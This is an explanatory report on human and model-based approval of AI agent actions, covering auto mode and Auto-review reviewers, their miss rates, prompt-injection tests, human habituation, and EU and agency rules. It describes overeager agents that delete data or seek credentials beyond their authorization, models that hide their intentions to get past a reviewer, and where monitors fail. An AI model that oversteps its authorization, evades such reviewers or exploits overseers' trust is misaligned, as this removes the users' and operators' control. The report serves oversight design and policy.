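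Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that it had put most of its engineering effort into containment, and that many of its most surprising security failures had happened there. Some occurred over network connections that the design permitted, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026). A useful agent needs some connections, so somebody still has to decide which ones to trust.

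### Allow, ask and deny rules

A developer might write standing rules that allow the project's test command, require approval before any code goes to a shared server, and deny access to the password file. Anthropic says that deny rules in Claude Code hold even in the mode that skips approval prompts.

Fatigue and persuasion don't affect a standing rule. But whoever writes the rule has to foresee the situation, which is hard enough that most of the rules in Yan's experiment were just "ask". Rules for shell commands also match the command's text, which doesn't always show what the command does.

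The most dangerous rule is a broad "allow". Someone who is tired of approving short Python scripts may allow every command that starts with "python". Python is a general programming language, so this rule permits nearly anything the user's account can do. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had made this rule.

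Standing rules are common outside OpenAI too. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company adds that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules for languages like Python that amount to the same thing, but it doesn't make clear whether those are shares of all users or only of the users with rules. Almost half of users had in effect switched off approval for shell commands if the shares are of all users, or about a quarter if they are only of those with rules.

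Permissions also tend to grow. A user clicks "always allow" to get past one prompt and has little reason to undo it later. Wang and colleagues call this scope creep, and found that only two of the 21 agent products they studied supported narrowing permissions again. When Michael and Roesner tested Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, they found no way within the app to withdraw its access to a folder. New sessions started without the permission, but old ones kept it.

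### Approving a plan

A user can also review a plan once, before the work starts. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads files, runs commands to explore the project and writes a proposal. It normally can't edit the code until the user approves the plan. The user can also rewrite the plan or ask the agent to keep planning. Anthropic explains that when users approve a plan, they choose whether to review each edit themselves or leave that to auto mode.

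The main benefit of asking people to approve a plan instead of individual commands is that they can judge whether it's what they wanted. Someone who asked for a new login page can tell that a plan to rebuild the customer database isn't what they meant, even if they wouldn't have understood the forty commands involved. They also see the plan while they are still thinking about the task.

People do seem to read plans. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts. (It had earlier reported that users approved 93% of prompts.) The comparison exaggerates how much more carefully users review plans, though, because they may also reject a harmless plan to ask for a different approach.

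A user who approves a plan gives up reviewing the actions themselves. Approval switches the session to another permission mode, which determines what the agent may do from then on. Agents often improvise when something goes wrong. After a login error, for example, one of Anthropic's agents searched for other credentials, a step no plan would have listed. The plan also can't reveal a hidden instruction that the agent reads after approval, so the plan "add up the invoices and email the totals to the auditor" would have looked fine.

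Claude Code also doesn't enforce plan mode's block on editing in terminal sessions where the user has made the prompt-skipping mode available. It still instructs the agent not to edit while planning, but doesn't block an attempted edit.

### How auto mode works

Anthropic introduced auto mode in *Auto mode for Claude Code* on March 24, 2026, the same day Willison (2026) was published. In August it began making auto mode the default for most subscribers, and by November new terminal sessions on every plan normally started in it. So Claude Code no longer starts by asking the user about each command, which it still did in the spring.

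Auto mode sorts actions into three tiers:

1. Actions that only read, and actions that one of the user's narrow allow rules covers, go ahead. The software sets aside broad rules, such as the one for Python, while auto mode is on.
2. Edits to most files in the project folder go ahead, because the user can review them later through version control.
3. A model reviewer checks nearly everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

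The reviewer must determine what the action would really do and whether the user authorized it. Anthropic instructs it to treat whatever the agent chose for itself as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. A request to "clean up my branches" therefore doesn't authorize a mass deletion. The default rules also block actions such as sending internal data outside, turning off logging and changing shared resources that the agent didn't create.

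The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations and the contents of the files and web pages it has read. This keeps the agent from talking the reviewer into approving an action, and hides an attacker's planted instructions from the reviewer. But if the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked it up or invented it. When Anthropic tried including the removed text, the reviewer did worse at catching overeager actions.

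When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent gets a reason and looks for a safer route. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user gets approval prompts again. This limit guards against repeated requests like those that succeeded at Uber.

Actions covered by the user's own "ask" rules go straight to the user for approval, as do recognized attempts to delete critical folders such as the home folder. If nobody answers a deletion prompt in the terminal within two minutes, the software refuses the deletion. A user can set limits in conversation, such as "don't push", and the reviewer will enforce them. But the software shortens long conversations and may drop the message that set the limit, so Anthropic recommends a deny rule to anyone who needs a guarantee.

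### What the error rates show

The reviewer works in two stages. A fast filter answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it blocks, the same model considers the action again, this time reasoning step by step. Anthropic tested the stages on three sets of actions:

| Test set | Type of mistake | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from Anthropic staff | False refusals | 8.5% | 0.4% |
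| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage reviews only the actions that the first stage blocked, so it can release a harmless action but can't catch a harmful one that the first stage allowed. Anthropic accepted missing more than twice as many of the overeager actions in order to remove about 95% of the false refusals. A reviewer that wrongly blocked one action in twelve would have driven users back to skipping all checks.

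Auto mode's 17% miss rate is based on about nine misses in 52 cases, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 9% to 30%. The false refusal rate is much more precise, at about 0.3% to 0.5%, because it comes from 10,000 actions.

The 52 cases also came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the test left out harmful actions that nobody noticed.

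In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. One user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the reviewer treated this as permission to overwrite the shared history of the code. Anthropic hadn't found a fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. It called auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who had been approving every action carefully.

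BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a stress test in which auto mode did much worse. The test used 128 scenarios based on four maintenance tasks, such as canceling jobs and clearing out old branches, with instructions that varied in how specific they were. Auto mode missed 115 of 142 dangerous actions (81.0%) and blocked 22 of 111 harmless ones (19.8%). The reported rates imply that 51 of the missed actions never reached the model reviewer because an earlier tier had let them through, so a better reviewer wouldn't have caught them. The researchers used another Claude model, with some human checking, to decide which actions were dangerous, and people could easily disagree about that when the instructions are unclear.

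Anthropic has since given the reviewer more facts, such as whether a deletion would destroy unsaved work and whether code is about to go somewhere public. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the reviewer with synthetic attacks before and after changes of this kind. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, and the improvement held for attacks that Anthropic hadn't been shown.

A model that reviews only the text of a command can miss hidden damage, just as a person can. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two cases in which auto mode allowed exactly the command the user had requested, and the command did hidden damage. In one, a tool that was supposed to copy a project to a test area also overwrote part of its source code. In the other, a database update also deleted three tables. The paper proposes running the command in a sandbox first and giving the model reviewer a short report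 of what changed. The reports showed the damage in both cases. A typical approval still took about three seconds, and the cost per task rose from 1.7 to 1.9 cents. A sandbox can't try out a real payment or a sent email, so these trial runs can't show every effect.

### OpenAI's version

OpenAI released Auto-review, its own model reviewer for Codex, in April 2026. It relies more on the sandbox and reviews only requests to go outside it. Trębacz and colleagues give a snapshot of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The other 720 would each have prompted the user under manual approval. Auto-review approved 713 of them and refused seven. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

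The reviewer's 99% approval rate is no more informative than a person's, so the planted tests are a better guide. Auto-review caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions, missing about one in ten. That miss rate is lower than auto mode's 17%, but the two companies used different cases, and OpenAI's were artificial.

Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers misled the reviewer into approving commands. They also don't claim that Auto-review protects against a model that hides its intentions, since such a model might make a harmless-looking request or do damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check actions.

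Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare the two products on 72 prompt injection scenarios, with ten attempts at each. No attack succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time with no reviewer at all, so the result is mostly due to the models themselves. The Codex figures are more useful for judging what supervision adds. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, which also keeps the sandbox on. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

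Users have little say in how these reviewers decide. Michael and Roesner found that Codex's reviewer covered either every tool in a session or none, so a user couldn't let it approve shell commands while still approving email actions themselves. In their view, commercial agents often make users choose between constant prompts and an AI reviewer they can't see into or control.

### Predicting what the user would say

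The companies' reviewers apply mostly the same default policy to everyone. Wu, Yang and colleagues, in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, tried to predict the individual user's answer instead. They asked 205 people to train an imaginary assistant by deciding what personal data it could share with which tools. People could answer "always", "never", or yes or no for one occasion. A language model then predicted each person's decisions from their earlier ones and those of people with similar habits.

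It was right 85.1% of the time. Accuracy rose to 94.4% on the quarter of requests where it was most confident, but automating only those would leave the other three-quarters for the user to answer. For people with no recorded decisions, accuracy was 66.9%. Always predicting "share" would have been right 69.3% of the time, because people in the test data agreed that often, but it would have gotten every refusal wrong.

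The overall figure doesn't show how often the model made the more harmful kind of mistake. The model predicted "share" for 15.2% of the requests that people had refused, or about 350 out of 2,319. Wu and colleagues tested it only on "always" and "never" answers, which made up fewer than half of all answers. They left out the cases where someone wanted to be asked again, which are presumably harder.

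An accurate prediction can also repeat the user's mistakes. When participants wrongly believed the imaginary assistant needed the data it asked for, they shared it about 78% of the time. A model that learned from those answers would overshare in the same way. It could still be useful for drafting someone's rules, which the person could then correct.

### The argument for keeping people

Wang and colleagues make the broadest case against leaving these decisions to models. They reviewed 59 papers, 21 agent products and 26 security add-ons as of April 2026. Limits on what an agent can reach appeared in 16 of the products, approval prompts in 15 and written policies in 14. They found no approach that was both easy on the user and highly secure. Prompts offer strong protection but wear people out. Limits take less effort but become looser over time. Written policies either require skills that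 most users lack or use plain language and rely on the agent to obey them. Wang and colleagues rated the approaches by judgment, and their rating of prompts as strong protection assumes a reviewer who reads them.

They also report that none of the 21 products had adopted "intent anchoring", in which software checks each action against the user's original request, and that no deployed product trusted a language model alone to decide whether an action was safe. That is hard to reconcile with auto mode, which had been available since March and does much the same thing. Auto-review followed within weeks. Even when the count was right, it measured only what companies had built, so it wasn't evidence of which approaches worked.

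Wang and colleagues' argument from missing information is stronger. Some decisions depend on facts that only the user knows, and a more capable model can't recover what nobody wrote down. Anthropic's analysis of auto mode's misses supports this, because the reviewer usually interpreted the command correctly but misjudged what the user had agreed to. But Wang and colleagues also call people the only available source of truth about whether an action fits their goals. People know what they want, but they may have no idea what a particular command will do, in which case their approval isn't reliable evidence that they want the result.

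### People and a model on the same commands

Whether to replace human reviewers depends on how well they review. A replacement's 17% miss rate would look poor if developers read everything, but it looks good compared with a developer who approves 97% of prompts without much thought.

Anthropic published the most direct comparison so far in August 2026. Through a research company, it paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work with an agent. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it. Anthropic then gave auto mode the same commands. The published totals imply this breakdown:

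| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89%. Auto mode alone would have stopped 937 commands, and requiring the testers' approval as well would have raised that to 943, so they would have added almost nothing. The testers also got worse as sessions went on, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is the decline expected from habituation, measured here on an agent's approval prompts.

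The testers' miss rate was 86%, far above the 55% that Hossain and colleagues measured with a conventional prompt. The low-prevalence effect could account for some of the gap, because half of the requests in that study were harmful, while each tester saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones.

There are good reasons to doubt that working developers would do this badly. The testers weren't using their own computers or code, so a wrong approval had no consequences for them, and similar conditions made people careless in the laboratory studies of certificate warnings. The commands were also blatant, and a model may catch those more easily than the overeager actions it tends to miss. Anthropic sells auto mode and didn't report how many harmless requests the testers refused. Still, auto mode would remain ahead on these commands even if the testers' true ability were five times higher.

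Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These percentages depend on how many sessions were flagged in each mode, as well as on how many were harmful. If each mode had 24 seriously harmful sessions, but 381 manual sessions and 1,000 auto mode sessions were flagged, the shares would still be 6.3% and 2.4%. Users also chose their own mode, and people doing riskier work may have chosen manual approval.

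Neither test compares a model with working developers on the same real requests from the developers' own projects. Until someone runs that comparison, the case for replacing human approval is strong for routine prompts that people click through but unproven for careful review. People using the best screen in Hossain and colleagues' study missed 24% of harmful requests, which is within the range of possible miss rates for auto mode on overeager actions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

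In OpenAI's snapshot, only three in 10,000 actions led to a request to a person, each after the reviewer had refused and the agent had found no other way forward. People should be less habituated to prompts this rare, and the prompts are more likely to deserve a refusal. Trębacz and colleagues don't report how users answered them.

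## What laws and official guidance ask of the human reviewer

In most workplaces, the company that uses an agent decides whether a person must approve its actions. The European Union has passed a law that will limit that choice, and security agencies in several countries have published advice. Most of it calls for a competent person in charge, but much less of it covers how to check whether that person catches problems.

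### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act is the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Many of its rules apply only to "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes software for sorting job applicants. Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops such a system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, as it stood in July 2026, the people assigned to oversee a system must be able to:

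- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- stop it safely, with a "stop" button or something similar

None of these five abilities requires a person to approve a decision before it takes effect. A recruiter could have all five even if the software rejected applicants automatically and the recruiter stepped in only when somebody complained.

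The article requires approval only for systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces. The organization using such a system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. As with Saltzer and Schroeder's two keys, the second check adds nothing if the reviewer copies the first. But EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. A false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border, so the exception covers some of the cases where a second opinion is most valuable.

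The provision on automation bias is unusual for a law because it names a psychological effect. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) describe it as a duty on providers to enable awareness of the bias. Awareness is a low standard, since people can know about a bias and still act on it. A provider might try to comply with a paragraph in the manual, but in Li and colleagues' experiment, hardly anyone who got only a notice at the start could describe the attack. A regulator could object that such a paragraph doesn't make the oversight "effective", which the article also requires.

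The organization that uses the system, called the deployer, has its own duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, it must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also keep the system logs it controls for at least six months, and suspend use of the system if it has reason to think the system is dangerous.

The US Air Force had a similar rule about competence for its two-person teams. Authority and support are at least as important in an office. An employee whose manager complains about every override arguably has neither, even if they are well trained. But deployers are free to organize their staff as they choose, and neither article limits how many cases one person may oversee.

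### Which systems it covers, and from when

Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on what it is used for. The European Commission lists biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, migration, asylum and border control among the areas covered, along with AI built into products such as lifts and toys. A coding agent isn't high-risk just because it is an agent, so Article 14 normally won't apply to a developer who approves its commands. The same agent could be covered if a company used it to rank job applicants.

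These rules don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the listed areas, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products. Lawmakers said they delayed the rules because the technical standards that companies need for compliance were late.

The rules are more lenient for older systems. If a provider puts a hiring tool on the market in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design, the high-risk rules may never apply to it. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

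The same amendment weakened a general duty on training. Companies previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI knew enough about it, but now they only have to take measures to support that knowledge. The separate requirement to train people who oversee high-risk systems remains.

Once the rules apply, a large company that breaks them could be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has already published a guideline on Article 14. The European Commission also has to issue guidelines on the high-risk requirements, which may settle how much a provider must do about automation bias.

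### What security agencies advise about agents

Official guidance on AI agents is more specific about approval than the AI Act, but it is only advice. In May 2026, six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom jointly wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). It recommends using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and requiring a person's approval before any high-impact action, such as resetting a system, sending data out of the network or deleting critical records.

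The agencies want the system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval. This rules out relying on an agent to request approval when it is uncertain.

How the advice applies to a model reviewer is less clear. OpenAI's staff wrote the policy for Auto-review, but a model applies it, and the model's verdict determines whether the user hears about a request. The agencies recommend having a second agent check new tasks against policy. They suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. They seem to accept model reviewers as an extra check, but not as a replacement for people when the stakes are high.

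They also advise holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. In one of their scenarios, a malicious employee tells an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs." The agent has permission to do both, so it deletes records that an investigator might need. The request sounds like routine maintenance, and a model reviewer might well approve it. A rule that holds every log deletion would send this one to a person even if nothing had marked it as suspicious, but that person would still have to recognize that it was.

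The agencies also recommend regularly testing whether an agent can get past its safeguards, including the human in the loop. An organization that did this with planted requests would learn its reviewers' approximate miss rate. The agencies don't set an acceptable rate or estimate how many requests a person can review well.

Later Australian advice varies in how much approval it recommends. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) told organizations to keep human approval for high-impact or sensitive actions. In August, after an incident involving an agent, it recommended more broadly that a person "review, approve and monitor agent actions".

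In 2023, the US standards institute NIST published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. The framework calls on organizations to define, assess and document how people will oversee their AI systems. It was written before agents were common and doesn't specify which agent actions need approval. In early 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation consulted companies on how to secure agents.

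OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of software security risks, includes "human-agent trust exploitation" in its top ten for agentic applications. In such cases, an agent, or an attacker working through one, uses a person's trust to get a harmful action approved. OWASP therefore treats the reviewer as a possible target as well as a safeguard.

### The Singapore Consensus and the companies

The 2026 Singapore Consensus is a statement of research priorities in AI safety, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. In a companion report on managing agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) take the view that people can't approve every action once agents carry out long, complex tasks. They want people to approve actions at chosen points, combined with live monitoring, batch review and help from other AI systems.

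To choose those points, they cite a framework from Singapore's government with four triggers for approval:

- high-stakes decisions
- irreversible actions
- unusual behavior by the agent
- limits the user has set

Software can apply some of these triggers more easily than others. A rule can hold every payment for approval because payments are hard to reverse. Spotting unusual behavior requires a monitor with a baseline of normal behavior, and the monitor will also miss some cases.

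The companion report also summarizes what companies told NIST. Perplexity and Anthropic both called approval fatigue a core vulnerability. Microsoft argued that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person. In separate work, researchers at Google DeepMind predicted attacks designed to wear reviewers out or to exploit their automation bias with harmless-looking summaries.

These companies sell agents, and customers like agents that interrupt them less, so the companies' preference for fewer approvals is also good for business. But the evidence for fatigue doesn't depend on them, because Vance and colleagues measured it with phone permission warnings years earlier.

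Bengio and colleagues favor "graduated autonomy", in which an agent that proves reliable needs fewer approvals. But a good record is weak evidence that an agent will avoid rare disasters. If an agent takes 1,000 independent actions without a serious mistake, its true rate of serious mistakes could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence, or about 30 in the next 10,000 actions. An organization might accept this for file edits but not for payments. The record also includes only the mistakes that somebody noticed.

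### Whether approval should count as a control

Security practitioners disagree about how much to rely on human approval. Some say that it shouldn't count as a control at all and that limits on an agent should be set in code. In an August 2026 article headlined *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say*, TechTarget predicts that large companies will deploy agents by the thousands.

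This camp's case is stronger at that scale. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, and each asks for approval ten times an hour. At 16.3 seconds per decision, the median with the conventional prompt in Hossain and colleagues' study, the company would need about 45 people who did nothing but review requests. A limit in code takes almost no extra computing to apply to each additional request, and it works the same way every time.

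*Why human-in-the-loop authorization is essential for securing AI agents* (Sarginson, 2026) takes the opposite side and calls for "verifiable" human authorization. A click on "Allow" is weak evidence that a particular person agreed to a particular action, since a program may be able to fake the click. A stronger check would require the person to touch a hardware key, which then signs the exact payment or command. The system could refuse to act without that signature.

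This would also be a limit in code, so the two sides are closer than their headlines suggest, though they still disagree about how much the person adds. A signature can prove who approved a payment and that nobody changed the amount afterwards, but not that the person understood what they were signing. It therefore does more to improve the record than to help stop harmful actions, although it would stop an attacker who can't get a signature.

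Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argued in August 2026 that oversight can work only if developers and employers support the overseer's attention and skill. On this view, it makes little sense to add a reviewer and then blame people in general when the reviewer fails.

Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment fixed more hidden faults after getting feedback, which is some evidence for this view. They still missed about half, so support may not be enough where a single miss would be disastrous.

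The disagreement is partly about how to interpret results like those of Anthropic's testers, who approved most of the dangerous commands. People who want limits in code can take these results as the level of protection human reviewers provide, while those who agree with Mitchell and colleagues can blame the testers' working conditions. Blaming the conditions would be hard to defend if trained reviewers with few requests and good information did just as badly.

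### How oversight can excuse a bad system

Requiring human oversight may do harm even if the overseer is no worse than having none. In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, a speaker warns that too many people see human oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying about the AI.

Ben Green developed this objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies and argued that the evidence doesn't support their assumption that people can reliably correct an algorithm's mistakes. As a result, he argued, the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm.

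Suppose, for example, that a city is considering software that would wrongly reject 1,000 benefit claims a year. Officials are uneasy, but they agree to buy it because a caseworker will check each rejection. The caseworkers correct 200 of the mistakes. Oversight has helped 200 people compared with using the software unchecked. But if the city would otherwise have turned the software down, the promise of oversight has led to 800 wrongful rejections. A fair comparison would subtract from those 800 the mistakes that caseworkers would have made without the software.

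Whether this happens in practice depends on what the city would have done, which is hard to establish. Green's argument is also about government decisions, so it applies less directly to a developer using a coding agent. But companies can make the same mistake by giving an agent access to a live database because "a human approves everything".

Green proposes moving the burden of proof to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using it and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the agency's case and reject it. For an approval gate, this would mean measuring the gate's miss rate before relying on it.

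Article 14 partly addresses the objection because it requires oversight in addition to the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, so a provider can't substitute a reviewer for an accurate system. But it does not require published evidence that the oversight works.

### The moral crumple zone

Green worries about institutions escaping blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish had already described how blame tends to fall on the human operator of an automated system, who had little power to prevent the failure. She compares the operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, except that the operator's blame protects the technology and the company behind it.

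One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room suggested it was shut, because the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators acted on this false information, and early accounts put much of the blame on them. Another case is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly in conditions they had little practice handling because of automation.

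An approval prompt can put someone in the same position. If a developer approves a routine build that turns out to contain a malicious component, the log will show the approval, and the vendor can accurately say that the user approved the command. The log may not show that the prompt contained no sign of the danger, or that the developer had answered two hundred similar prompts that week.

Elish's cases show how blame can shift to an operator, but not how often this happens. Operators sometimes make serious mistakes they could have avoided. Her argument is a reason to ask what an operator could see and change before deciding how much to blame them.

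### The case for a named approver

Supporters of human approval argue that it is useful even if reviewers catch few mistakes, because somebody must have the authority to spend a company's money or refuse a person's application. An agent can't lose its job or appear before a court. If a named person approved the decision, the people it affects know whom to challenge, and the approver may be able to reverse it.

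Responsibility can get lost when no person is named as the approver. The six security agencies describe several AI agents that approve payments together, each handling part of the decision. When a payment goes wrong, the logs are scattered, and it is hard to tell which agent or design choice caused the error. Naming an approver doesn't identify the cause, but it means someone can deal with an unpaid supplier's complaint before the cause is found.

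The reply is sound, but it doesn't justify requiring approval of every action. An organization can accept responsibility without making an employee click "Allow" each time. For example, banks in the United States generally refunded customers after phishing without first identifying an employee who had approved the fraudulent transaction. The AI Act also puts its duties on providers and deployers, not on the individual overseer, and gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation.

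Who is named also matters. If an agent with access to every customer record leaks them, the employee who clicked "Allow" on the last step may have had ten seconds and one line of text to judge by, while the manager who granted the access had weeks to consider it and could have limited it. Naming the manager would give customers someone with the power to fix the problem, and would make it much harder to call the arrangement a crumple zone.
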